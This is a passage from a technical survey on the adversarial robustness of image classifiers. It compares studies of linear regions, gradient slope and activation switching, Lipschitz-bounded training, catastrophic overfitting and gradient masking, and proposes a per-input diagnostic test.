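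The choice of gradient matters too. Sotoudeh and Thakur describe the gradient at the clean image as the one that FGSM uses, which would make it the gradient of the loss. For two classes, the usual loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the size of its gradient is the size of the margin's gradient times

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{m}}.$$

As the margin falls from 3 to 0, this factor rises from about 0.05 to 0.5, so even a purely linear classifier would have an average gradient error of about 350%. However, ExactLine treats the gradient as constant on each piece, which is true of the scores but not of the loss. The comparison may therefore have used gradients of the scores, in which case this objection does not apply.

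### How well a linear approximation predicts the scores

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) came to almost the opposite conclusion after measuring two networks trained to resist attacks. One was Swin-L, a vision transformer with GELU activations, tested on ImageNet with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. The other was WRN-28-10, a convolutional network tested on CIFAR-100, the hundred-class version of CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255.

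For each test image x, Melamed and colleagues chose a perturbation v and divided it into 100 equal steps. With vᵢ as the first i steps and N as the network's output, they computed

$$\alpha=\frac{\lVert\nabla N(x)-\nabla N(x+v_i)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla N(x)\rVert},\qquad
\alpha_{\text{part}}=\frac{\lVert\nabla N(x+v_{i+1})-\nabla N(x+v_i)\rVert}{\lVert\nabla N(x)\rVert}.$$

The first measure is the total change in gradient from the clean image, and the second is the change over a single step. Along random directions, both were very small and varied little between images. Along the gradient, the change per step was still very small, but the total change was larger and varied much more.

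A small change in the gradient per step is weak evidence of linearity, because the size of the change depends on how finely the path is divided. If each of 100 steps changes the gradient by 1% of its original length, the total change is 100% of that length when all the changes point the same way, and 10% when they are perpendicular to one another.

The two kinds of perturbation also differed in length. The random perturbation changed every pixel value by the full budget, except where values were clipped at the ends of the pixel range. The gradient perturbation was the gradient scaled so that its largest entry equalled the budget. If the gradient's entries were normally distributed, this perturbation would be less than a third as long as the random one on CIFAR-100. The gradient perturbation therefore changed the gradient more even though it was probably much shorter, so the contrast between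 the two directions is larger than the raw values show.

The average total change was nearly the same for both networks, although ImageNet images have almost 50 times as many input values. Melamed and colleagues take this as a sign that near-linearity also holds in adversarial directions, since their definition requires that the relative change in gradient not grow with dimension. The comparison is weak evidence at best, because the networks also differ in architecture, training data and budget.

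In a second experiment, they followed the path from an image to an adversarial example and compared the network's class scores with those of its linear approximation at the clean image. In the examples they plotted, the network's scores were not exactly linear but stayed close to the approximation. The scores looked less linear for an image on which AutoAttack, a standard combination of attacks, had failed. They conjecture that networks are less linear in the adversarial directions of images that are hard to attack.

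| Study | Test | Networks | Result in the adversarial direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Number of affine pieces | ReLU networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Median density 1.36 and 1.78 times that of a random direction, after normal training |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur | Whole gradient | ReLU networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10 | Average error above 250% |
| Melamed and colleagues | Whole gradient | Robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | Larger change than in random directions, with high variance |
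| Melamed and colleagues | Class scores | Robust networks for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | Linear approximation close in plotted examples |

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The linear approximation can still predict the scores well when a path crosses hundreds of regions and the gradient changes considerably along it. The studies also used different networks, and robust training tends to make networks more linear. Melamed and colleagues accept that standard classifiers are not entirely linear over adversarial distances, because multi-step attacks succeed more often than FGSM.

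Only one of the four tests, the comparison of scores, directly separates slope from switching, because the linear approximation gives exactly the slope part of each margin. The close match in the plotted examples therefore supports Lipschitz vulnerability as the explanation for those images. This evidence does not extend to normally trained networks, and in Swin-L the remainder is smooth curvature, not activation crossings.

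### Several predicted classes in one linear region

If a single linear region contains more than one predicted class, an input can change class without switching any unit. Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Empirical Studies on the Properties of Linear Regions in Deep Neural Networks*, searched for such regions in MNIST networks with three hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs. Each region is defined by 4,640 linear inequalities, one for each of the 3,072 units and two for the limits on each of the 784 pixel values. Because the class scores are affine within a region, a standard optimiser can find the point in it with the highest probability for any given class. If the network assigns that point to the class, the region contains the class.

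They did this for the regions around 1,000 test images. Some networks used batch normalisation or dropout, which switches off random units during training.

| Training | Classes per region, learning rate 0.001 | Classes per region, learning rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.116 | 8.766 |
| Batch normalisation | 1.083 | 2.622 |
| Dropout | 1.012 | 1.048 |

With the lower learning rate, the average region of the plain network contained nearly nine of the ten digits. The two plain networks had almost the same test accuracy, 97.8% and 98.0%, so this difference cannot be detected from accuracy. The result also contradicts an earlier conjecture that two inputs in the same linear region are unlikely to be classified differently.

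Slope alone can therefore change a decision, but these points were far from the original images. In the network with nearly nine classes per region, the farthest of the ten points was on average 23.8 away from the original image in L2 distance. Pixel values ran from −1 to 1, so opposite corners of the input space are 56 apart. Zhang and Wu looked for the most confident point of each class, which may lie well beyond the nearest decision boundary, so their distances do not rule out a small adversarial perturbation inside the region.

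The result is compatible with the nearby activation switches that Croce and colleagues found in other networks, because a region can be very narrow in one direction and very long in another.

Zhang and Wu also measured the width of the regions at different decision boundaries, using the radius of the largest ball that fits inside each region. On the line from a test image to the average image of another class, the region at the boundary was usually narrower than the region around the test image. On the line to a PGD example, the widths were more like those around the test images. The measurements give no sign that PGD finds boundaries where the network divides the input space most finely, but they do not show how much the slope changes between neighbouring regions.

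In a further experiment, Zhang and Wu compared gradients in neighbouring regions. They moved up to 0.2 away from each image in 100 random directions perpendicular to the gradients of all the class scores. In each new region, they compared the gradient of the margin between the two leading classes with the gradient at the image. The two gradients generally pointed in very similar directions, slightly less so with batch normalisation. This agrees with the nearly constant gradients in random networks, but the experiment tested only a short distance. Szegedy and colleagues' average perturbation for a small MNIST network corresponds to an L2 length of about 3.2 on this pixel scale, sixteen times the maximum distance Zhang and Wu tested.

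Zhang and Wu also found that, in almost all the regions around test images, the gradients of different units' inputs pointed in more similar directions in deeper layers. This is a reason not to rely too much on the proofs for random networks. Dropout and the higher learning rate strengthened the alignment, and batch normalisation weakened it. They also tried starting with orthogonal weights, but the orthogonality disappeared during training. When many units have similar gradients, a single perturbation can change all their inputs quickly at once. Differences in gradient direction can then no longer make the effects on the margin cancel, though mixed signs in the units' sensitivities still may.

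### Searching one region at a time

Attacks also provide measurements, because the size of a successful perturbation is an upper bound on the distance to the decision boundary. *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks* (Croce and Hein, 2018) builds an attack from the geometry of linear regions. Inside one region, finding the shortest L2 perturbation that changes the decision is a convex quadratic program, which standard software solves efficiently. Checking every region would give the shortest perturbation overall, but there are far too many to check.

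The attack therefore randomly chooses which regions to check. It starts with a perturbation from DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly replaces the network with a linear approximation, and shortens that perturbation until it just reaches the decision boundary. It then solves the quadratic program in the clean image's region and alternates between two searches. The first samples points around several good perturbations, including some up to 1.5 times as long as the best so far, and the second samples points close to the best one. For each point, the attack solves the quadratic program in the region containing it. With Croce and Hein's settings, the attack checks at most 1,531 regions per image.

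They first tested their attack against an exact solver on two very small MNIST networks, and it found the shortest perturbation for all 50 test images. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which they considered the best available in 2018, found perturbations 2.7% and 6.9% longer than necessary on average, and about 45% longer in the worst cases. Their attack took at most about 2 seconds per image on average, compared with more than 1,000 seconds for their implementation of the exact method.

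The main comparison covered 18 fully connected networks with one, five or ten hidden layers of 1,024 ReLUs. Each depth had one normally trained and one adversarially trained network on each of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs. In 16 networks, the Carlini–Wagner perturbations were longer on average, by between 1.3% and 9.0%. In the other two, both ten-layer MNIST networks, they were 1.1% and 0.3% shorter. Croce and Hein also count the adversarially trained one as a success, for a total of 17 out of 18, because Carlini–Wagner found no adversarial example for 61 of its 500 images.

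Individual images differ widely from these averages. For one traffic sign, the Carlini–Wagner perturbation was five times as long as the one from the region search, while for one MNIST digit it was 27% as long. Croce and Hein reran their region search on 79 MNIST images for which Carlini–Wagner had found a clearly shorter perturbation. After seven runs, the region search had the shorter perturbation for 24 of them. Therefore, neither attack reliably measures the true distance for a particular image.

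The region search shows that the best perturbation may lie in a region that a gradient attack does not reach. Zhang and Wu suggest that PGD's random starts help for a similar reason, because the added noise brings more regions into the search. But the average gain was at most 9%, so gradients usually led Carlini–Wagner to a perturbation of nearly the same length. This does not establish that the slope at the clean image was responsible, because Carlini–Wagner recomputes the gradient for up to 10,000 iterations and can cross many regions.

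Checking whether the shortest adversarial perturbation ends in the clean image's linear region gives more direct evidence. If it does, the whole path lies in that region, because linear regions are convex, so the image has Lipschitz vulnerability. Croce and Hein report that this happened in some cases but do not say how many.

DeepFool's repeated linear approximation was much less reliable on the one-layer MNIST network after adversarial training. Its perturbations were on average 16% longer than those of the region search after normal training, but 111% longer after adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, the figures were about 6% and 5%. A possible cause of the MNIST result is gradient masking, in which flat gradients at the training images hide sharp curvature nearby. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) describes this pattern in several defences.

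### Using the slope to choose a target

*MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* uses the gradient at the clean image to choose which wrong classes to attack. Many attacks aim at one wrong class at a time, and trying all 999 wrong classes in ImageNet would take too long. AutoAttack aims at the nine with the highest scores. MALT ranks the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes by slope distance (the margin over a class divided by the length of that margin's gradient) and aims at the nine with the smallest values.

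Suppose the margin of "cat" is 2.1 over "dog" and 3.1 over "truck", and the gradients of these margins have lengths 10 and 31. Dividing each margin by its gradient's length gives slope distances of 0.21 for dog and 0.1 for truck, so MALT targets truck first, even though dog has the higher score. In a linear classifier, this ranking always puts first the class that takes the smallest L2 perturbation to reach. The experiments used L-infinity budgets, for which the linear theory divides the margin by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

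Melamed and colleagues tested nine robust models published between 2020 and 2024. MALT succeeded on every image that AutoAttack succeeded on and, for eight of the models, on a few more. The extra successes lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.07 percentage points, or seven of the 10,000 CIFAR-100 test images. For CIFAR-100, they took the best of five runs to reduce the effect of randomness, a choice that slightly favours MALT. In two of the ImageNet examples, the successful target classes had the 18th and 52nd highest scores, so AutoAttack had not targeted them.

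MALT was about five times as fast as AutoAttack on ImageNet and about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100. A full run of AutoAttack takes 9,727 forward and backward passes through the network, including 5,000 for an attack that uses no gradients, 2,727 for an attack called FAB, and 1,800 for a targeted version of PGD. MALT runs the same targeted attack with different targets and adds 100 passes to rank the possible targets. It is faster because it leaves out the other attacks, so the speedup does not measure linearity. The ranking lets MALT omit those attacks without losing any successes.

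The classes on which the attacks succeeded provide better evidence. On Swin-L, more of the successful attacks reached MALT's first choice than the class with the next-highest score. The slopes at the clean image therefore help predict which decision boundary is easiest to reach.

However, the ranking can be correct even if the slopes change. If every margin became five times as steep a short distance from the image, the distances to dog and truck would both shrink to roughly a fifth, and truck would still be closer. MALT would choose the right target, although the slope part would account for only about a fifth of the fall in margin.

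## Training experiments that reduce one source at a time

Measuring a finished network shows how much of a fall in margin comes from slope and how much from switching. Training experiments can test what happens when one of them is reduced. Researchers add a constraint or penalty aimed at the slope or at the switches, train a new network, and compare its robustness with that of an ordinary one.

The experiments use two measures of robustness. Accuracy under attack is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after an attack. It may overestimate robustness, because a stronger attack might succeed on more images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and with a guarantee that no perturbation within the budget changes the label. This may underestimate robustness, because an image without a guarantee may still be safe.

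### Limiting the slope everywhere

The most direct way to reduce Lipschitz vulnerability is to build a network with a small global Lipschitz constant. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to control each weight matrix W. A penalty on the size of WᵀW − I, where I is the identity matrix, pushes W towards orthogonality but does not guarantee it. A parameterisation computes W from unconstrained numbers with a formula that always gives a norm of at most 1. Manifold optimisation starts from an orthogonal matrix and takes only steps that keep it orthogonal.

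Orthogonal matrices keep the product of the layer norms at 1 at any depth. They also remove one cause of looseness in the product bound, because they stretch all directions equally. If the class scores have a joint L2 Lipschitz constant of 1, the gap between any two scores can shrink at a rate of at most √2, so the predicted class cannot change within an L2 distance of m(x)/√2 from x.

A small constant is worthless by itself. Dividing every score by 1,000 divides the Lipschitz constant by 1,000, but it does the same to the margins and leaves every decision unchanged. Training must therefore also demand large margins. One loss that does so is

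$$\max\{0,\ \sqrt2\,\varepsilon-m(x)\},$$

which is zero only when the correct class wins by enough to guarantee a distance of ε. Brau and colleagues point out that an ordinary network may have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one and still lose it over a far shorter distance.

A global limit on the slope also caps the harm from switching, because it applies in every linear region, including those beyond a crossing. If the margin has Lipschitz constant K and the slope part of a perturbation of length r accounts for a fall of p, the switching part can add at most

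$$Kr-p.$$

This holds even if units switch state. The method therefore limits both sources, so we cannot tell from its success which one made the original network fragile.

### What the slope limit costs

In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained the largest networks of this kind so far, with up to two billion parameters. They kept the weight matrices orthogonal by manifold optimisation and replaced ReLU with an activation that takes the absolute value of some entries and leaves the rest unchanged.

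The activation affects what such a network can express. An inactive ReLU passes no gradient, so a network of orthogonal matrices and ReLUs tends to be flatter than its Lipschitz limit allows, which makes large margins hard to reach. An absolute value has a slope of −1 below zero and 1 above it, so it preserves the gradient's length. A network that uses absolute values can also compute |x| with weight norms that multiply to 1, whereas Huster and colleagues proved that a ReLU network needs a product of at least 2 in the L-infinity norm. Crossing zero changes the slope of an absolute value by 2, compared with 1 for a ReLU, but this doesn't affect the Lipschitz guarantee.

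The table gives their results for L2 perturbations, with AOL, an earlier method that uses nearly orthogonal layers, for comparison.

| Dataset | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL, 136 million parameters | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 64 million | 81.5% | 71.2% | 45.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
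| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | LipNeXt, 512 million, with generated images | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |

These budgets are small. An L2 budget of 36/255 lets an attacker change one value of a CIFAR-10 image by 36 levels, or all 3,072 values by about 0.65 levels each, so the certified figures are not comparable with accuracy under the usual L-infinity budget of 8 levels per value.

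The best clean accuracy, 92.7%, is close to the 94.78% of the standard network that Salvatore and colleagues tested, though the certified network was trained with extra images. The loss of clean accuracy is clearer on ImageNet. When Hu and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter design for a budget of 36/255, it reached 57.0% clean accuracy and 41.2% certified accuracy. When they trained it for a budget of 1, clean accuracy fell to 41.0% and certified accuracy at that budget was 22.4%. The best earlier Lipschitz-based result they list for the larger budget is 14.2%.

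Some of this accuracy loss comes from underfitting. On 400 ImageNet classes, making the network four times as wide raised clean accuracy from 40.5% to 51.7% and certified accuracy at a perturbation budget of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%. Extra width should have helped less if the slope limit alone had held accuracy down. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, however, using four times as many parameters raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy at 108/255. Hu and colleagues saw the same pattern when they scaled further and attributed it to overfitting on a small dataset.

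The slope limit also rules out standard attention layers. Attention multiplies the input by weights that depend on the input, so its slope has no upper limit over all inputs. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified distances comparable to those of convolutional networks. LipNeXt uses no attention and mixes information between image positions by shifting features sideways, which preserves lengths exactly.

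### Moving the switches away from the data

On the switching side, Croce and colleagues turned the two distances in their one-region guarantee into a training penalty:

$$\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{d_{\text{switch}}(x)}{\gamma_B}\right)+\max\!\left(0,\,1-\frac{d_{\text{slope}}(x)}{\gamma_D}\right).$$

The first term is positive when a unit switches within a distance γ_B of a training image. The second is positive when the distance to the decision boundary predicted from the slope at the image, d_slope, is less than γ_D. d_slope is counted as negative for a misclassified image. The method averages each term over several of the nearest boundaries, because moving only the nearest one makes training slow, and gradually reduces that number during training.

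The first term does not by itself favour robust functions. At input A in the earlier two-unit network, the margin is 1 and the x₂ unit turns on at a distance of 0.1. Training could move this switch out to 0.5 in two ways:

$$m_1=2-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_2-5),$$
$$m_2=17-\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+1)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(10x_2+5).$$

Both have a margin of 1 and a stability radius of 0.5 at the origin. In the first, the unit is off and the shortest adversarial perturbation has length 0.53. In the second, the unit is already on and the slope is 30, so a perturbation of 0.033 is enough. Pushing a switch away can thus turn activation-switching vulnerability into Lipschitz vulnerability and make the input more fragile. The second term of the penalty discourages this.

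Kai Xiao and co-authors (not the group that proposed k-winners-take-all) trained for stable ReLUs more directly, with a loss that penalizes units whose sign can change within the perturbation budget. Croce and colleagues compared the two methods on a small convolutional network. The table shows error rates, so lower is better. The last column gives an upper bound, obtained by combining several verification methods, on the error that any attack could cause.

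| Dataset and L-infinity budget | Training | Clean error | Error under attack | Proven limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | ordinary | 0.91% | 74.0% | 100% |
| | adversarial | 0.82% | 3.0% | 100% |
| | stable ReLUs | 1.32% | 4.9% | 5.7% |
| | region penalty | 1.65% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| | region penalty and adversarial | 1.19% | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | ordinary | 24.63% | 91.0% | 100% |
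| | adversarial | 27.04% | 52.5% | 88.5% |
| | stable ReLUs | 38.88% | 50.1% | 54.1% |
| | region penalty | 34.61% | 57.5% | 61.0% |
| | region penalty and adversarial | 35.38% | 47.9% | 54.2% |

The figures for stable ReLUs come from that method's own paper and cover the full test sets, while the others cover 1,000 images. On MNIST, adversarial training (training on attacked images) reduced the error under attack to 3.0%, but the verifiers could not certify any images. Adding the region penalty left the error under attack roughly unchanged and lowered the proven upper limit on that error from 100% to 3.6%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered both figures, but clean error rose from 27% to 35%.

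Croce and colleagues also compared networks trained with the slope term alone to networks trained with both terms, choosing pairs with similar clean error. This comes close to testing switching by itself. Adding the region term to move the switches away made robustness easier to prove in all six fully connected networks, raising the average L2 distance that a verifier could guarantee by a factor of 1.4 to 5.3. It did not consistently make attacks harder, as the average distance at which the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded rose in three networks, fell in two and stayed the same in one.

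In the fully connected traffic-sign networks trained with both terms, the remaining fragility is almost entirely Lipschitz vulnerability, because the slope distance is smaller than the stability radius at nearly all test images. This fragility can still be considerable. In another one-layer traffic-sign network that Croce and colleagues trained with the penalty, the error under an L2 attack of length 0.2 was 33.2%, compared with 37.5% for an ordinary network.

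### Penalising errors in the linear prediction

*Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, by Qin, Martens and colleagues, leaves the number of switches alone and penalises their combined effect. The training objective is

$$\ell(x)+\lambda\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)+\mu\,|d^{*}\!\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|.$$

Here γ is again the largest error of the linear prediction within the budget, d* is the perturbation that produces it, and λ and μ weight the two penalties. The last term is the size of the slope part for d*, so the full objective targets both sources.

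On CIFAR-10 with the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, linearity training gave 52.81% accuracy under the strongest attack tested, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training of the same network. Switching from a weaker attack to the strongest one lowered a smaller network's accuracy by 2.2 percentage points after linearity training and 5.6 after adversarial training. This is consistent with the method's purpose, because a single gradient approximates a more linear function better. On 1,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255, accuracy under attack was 47.0% with linearity training and 39.7% with adversarial training, and training took 7 hours rather than 36. With a budget of 16/255, linearity training no longer had an advantage. Its accuracy under attack was 6.1%, compared with 6.3% for adversarial training, and its clean accuracy was 13 points lower.

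A CIFAR-10 network trained with μ set to zero, and with only two gradient steps to find d*, kept 44.50% accuracy under the strongest attack. This is not a pure test of non-linearity, because the loss's own curvature also counts towards γ. If a linear two-class model has a margin of 2 and the budget is large enough to reduce it to zero, the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), rises from 0.127 to 0.693. The linear prediction is 0.365, an error of 0.33. With half the slope, the error is only 0.07, so penalising γ also penalises steepness, even in a network with no units to switch.

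Qin and colleagues prove a general version of this link. Apart from an approximation error,

$$|d\cdot\nabla\ell(x)|\le\sqrt{\frac{2\,\gamma(\varepsilon,x)}{p}},$$

where p is the probability that the network gives the true class. They present it as a reason why γ alone is a sufficient penalty. It is also a reason not to credit the whole 44.50% to reduced curvature. Their networks use softplus instead of ReLU, so the non-linearity in question is smooth curvature and not literal crossings.

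### Catastrophic overfitting and gradient masking

Qin and colleagues also varied the number of PGD steps in ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10.

| PGD steps in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under strong attack | Size of γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.42% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 2 | 83.67% | 0.0% | about 10 |
| 4 | 87.70% | 45.91% | about 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.20% | 46.03% | about 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.78% | 46.14% | about 0.1 |

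The network had no robustness with two steps, but four steps gave it nearly all the robustness that sixteen provide and made the linear prediction about a hundred times as accurate.

This kind of failure, called catastrophic overfitting, usually sets in suddenly. *SORA* (2026) describes accuracy under PGD falling to 0% within a few epochs (passes through the training data) while accuracy under FGSM rises quickly. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) adds that clean accuracy stays high, so testing on clean images or with the attack used in training doesn't reveal the problem.

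A made-up margin with one input value shows how a network can resist FGSM and fail under PGD. Let the clean input be x = 0, the budget 1, and

$$m(x)=1-0.5x-8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.2)+16\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-0.5).$$

The slope at the input is only 0.5, so a linear estimate predicts that no perturbation within the budget can remove the margin of 1. FGSM moves the input to x = 1, which raises the margin to 2.1. But the first unit turns on at x = 0.2, and the margin falls to zero at about 0.31 and to −1.65 at 0.5, before the second unit raises it again. An attack with steps of 0.1 succeeds on its fourth step. Switching accounts for 85% of the fall to zero, so this is activation-switching vulnerability despite the small slope at the input.

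Training on FGSM examples checks the margin only at the end of the full step, so a network can pass if its margin bends upwards just before that point, regardless of its value at smaller steps. The attack can then lower the loss instead of raising it. Lin (2025), in *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks*, found that training examples where this happens, which he calls "abnormal", accompany the collapse. Training on them distorts the decision boundary further, which produces more of them. Suppressing them prevented the collapse, which is stronger evidence that they help cause it than their presence alone.

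Other work explains the collapse in terms of what the network learns. Lin also describes "pseudo-robust shortcuts", by which a network passes the one-step test without learning robust features. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that the network almost completely loses features shared between classes. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) compares the collapse to a backdoor attack, in which a network learns to respond to a trigger. Here the trigger is the FGSM perturbation. These accounts could all be true of a network whose margin dips and recovers along the attack direction, because they concern how training produces such a function.

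The simplest remedy is to start each FGSM step from a random point. In the made-up example, a step starting at −0.5 would end at 0.5, in the middle of the dip, and training would then correct the dip. *SORA* credits earlier work with showing that random starts can prevent the collapse. But in Lin's experiment with a budget of 16/255, FGSM training with random starts still collapsed in the ninth epoch. A later variant, N-FGSM, draws the starting noise from a range wider than the budget.

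Catastrophic overfitting is one cause of gradient masking, where gradients near an input fail to lead an attack to nearby adversarial examples. The gradient may be almost zero, point towards a harmless region, or change so quickly that each step undoes the last. Qin and colleagues call gradient masking "gradient obfuscation" and plot the jagged loss surfaces that one- and two-step training produces.

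Because of gradient masking, a small local slope does not establish that a network is robust. A defence can reduce the slope at every test image and defeat FGSM by moving the steep regions slightly away from those images, while the shortest adversarial perturbations stay as short as before. A large gap between the success rates of one-step and many-step attacks suggests masking, but a small gap does not rule it out, because masking can defeat both kinds of attack.

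### Spiking units near their threshold

A study of spiking networks shows the same warning sign after training that targets switching. Wang and colleagues argue that units whose internal potential lies near the firing threshold flip easily and enlarge the gradients that an attacker uses. Under normally distributed noise, a unit one standard deviation from the threshold changes state 16% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for a unit three standard deviations away.

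The second claim needs care because moving units away from the threshold weakens the gradients that attacks follow, whether or not it removes any adversarial examples. A spiking unit's true slope is zero away from the threshold, so training replaces it with a surrogate, a smooth curve that peaks near the threshold. Gradient attacks use the surrogate too.

Threshold Guarding Optimization penalises potentials close to the threshold and adds random noise to each unit, so firing becomes probabilistic. It reduced the number of units near the threshold by about 40%. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and "PGD-40" means PGD with forty steps.

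| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.32% | 14.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with threshold guarding | 88.79% | 51.40% | 11.67% | 0.45% |
| Adversarial, with a Lipschitz penalty | 91.44% | 42.02% | 23.90% | 14.18% |
| The same, with threshold guarding | 87.33% | 69.16% | 54.59% | 33.13% |

Without adversarial training, threshold guarding raised accuracy under FGSM by 37 points, but accuracy was almost zero under forty steps of PGD, so most of the apparent gain was gradient masking. Combined with adversarial training and a Lipschitz penalty, threshold guarding more than doubled accuracy under the strongest attack in the table, so it may help when training also controls the rest of the function.

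Wang and colleagues tested the threshold penalty and the noise separately and together on CIFAR-100, adding them to adversarial training with a Lipschitz penalty. The threshold penalty alone raised accuracy under FGSM from 20.9% to 26.2%, but accuracy under PGD-40 fell from 6.9% to 6.2%. Noise alone raised accuracy under PGD-40 to 9.1%, and both together raised it to 9.3%. The small gain under PGD-40 thus came mainly from the noise, which turns each unit's average response from a step into a smooth curve.

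Noise also makes the attacker's gradients unreliable, which can inflate a method's score. Wang and colleagues therefore ran attacks that average each gradient over three repetitions. On CIFAR-100, their method scored 21.2% against a competing method's 16.9% after seven steps of a targeted attack, but only 7.40% against 7.33% after forty. Averaging over more repetitions might also narrow the gap at seven steps.

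### Smoother activations

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation removes the switching points but leaves a bend, whose sharpness sets how much it can contribute. In a network with one hidden layer, the earlier integral over the curvature gives

$$|\text{switching part}|\le\tfrac12\,\max|\sigma''|\,\sum_i|a_i|\,v_i^2 .$$

The largest second derivative of softplus is 0.25, so a unit whose input moves by 0.1 along the path contributes at most 0.00125 times its sensitivity a. A ReLU crossing could contribute up to 0.1 times a for the same movement.

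Training can undo this advantage, for example by multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 100 and dividing its outgoing weight by 100, which makes the softplus behave almost exactly like a ReLU. A smooth activation therefore limits switching only if the weights also stay moderate. Capping a unit's output at a maximum value similarly limits its total effect but adds a second switching point, where the sign rule reverses.

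Experiments with smooth activations give mixed results. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites earlier work by Xie and co-authors in which smooth activations improved adversarial training. They attributed the improvement to better gradients during the search for adversarial training examples. Better gradients would strengthen the training attack but would not necessarily make the trained network less prone to switching. In Qin and colleagues' comparison on one CIFAR-10 architecture, softplus raised accuracy under the strongest attack from 46.89% to 49.79% with standard adversarial training, but lowered it from 50.84% to 50.53% with TRADES, another robust training method.

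*Robustness as Architecture* (2025) tested replacing ReLUs with other activations in models that predict how people rate image quality. Replacing every ReLU consistently made the models more robust, but sometimes made their predictions agree less with human ratings. Replacing only the ReLUs in layers without pre-training could improve stability while maintaining performance. The paper concludes that a new activation is a weak defence by itself but can strengthen defences based on training.

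### Slope, margin and switching change together

Training that does not explicitly target activation patterns also changes them. In *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks, especially those trained with DiffAI, had up to five times fewer linear regions along a line of the same length. They leave open whether fewer regions make a network robust, robustness reduces the number of regions, or a third factor causes both.

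One candidate for the third factor is the size of the first-layer weights. Halving these weights in the two-unit network, with the constants unchanged, gives

$$m=2-\mathrm{ReLU}(0.5x_1+1)-3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(5x_2-1).$$

At A, the margin is still 1, but the starting slope falls from 1 to 0.5, the x₂ switch moves from 0.1 to 0.2, and the slope beyond the switch falls from 30 to 15. The shortest adversarial perturbation doubles from 0.133 to 0.267. In any ReLU network, this change amounts to stretching the input space around the origin by a factor of two, which halves every slope and, on average, the number of regions per unit of length. In a study of such networks, robustness would be correlated with having fewer regions, even though the number of regions had no separate effect.

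DiffAI trains a network to do well on a bound that a verifier computes. Such bounds are usually tighter when units cannot switch, so the training may favor stable units for that reason alone, as the results of Croce and colleagues suggest. Their comparison of networks trained with and without the region term comes closest to isolating switching, but they matched the networks only on clean error. The slopes and margins could still differ, so a change in the attack distance need not come from the switches.

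## Testing which source dominates for a given input

Training changes slopes, margins and switches together, so it is hard to tell from training experiments which source makes a particular input fragile. Testing a single input on a trained network avoids this problem because the network stays fixed. The five steps below require access to the network's parameters.

| Step | What to do | Origin |
|---|---|---|
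| 1 | Find the shortest adversarial perturbation | Published attacks |
| 2 | Compare its size with margin over local slope | Published ratio, with a new interpretation |
| 3 | Compute the slope and switching shares | New here, using published ways to find crossings |
| 4 | Swap the clean and perturbed activation patterns | New here, using published ways to fix a pattern |
| 5 | Undo the most harmful crossings | New here, with partial precedents |

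The combined procedure is a proposal. Its worked examples use small made-up networks, mainly the earlier two-unit network, in which input A = (0, 0) fails by switching and input B = (0, 0.12) fails by slope.

### Step 1: find the shortest adversarial perturbation

The test starts with the choice of norm because that choice can affect the result. At A, the slope part accounts for 0.4% of the effect of the shortest L2 perturbation and 13% of the effect of the shortest L-infinity perturbation, which changes both input values by 0.129.

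An attack with a fixed budget may return a perturbation much longer than necessary. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) tested a network that distinguishes ships from planes. For one photograph, an attack with an L2 budget of 0.5 found a perturbation of length 0.494, but a search for the closest point at which the two classes tie found one only 0.178 away. For another photograph, the closest such point was 2.14 away, so no attack with a budget of 0.5 was likely to succeed.

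Several published attacks search for short perturbations. *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses DeepFool to estimate the distance to the boundary because DeepFool's perturbations are particularly small. But *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that DeepFool is designed only to reach the boundary quickly and typically goes further than necessary. The attack introduced in that paper, FAB, biases its steps towards the original input and works with the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

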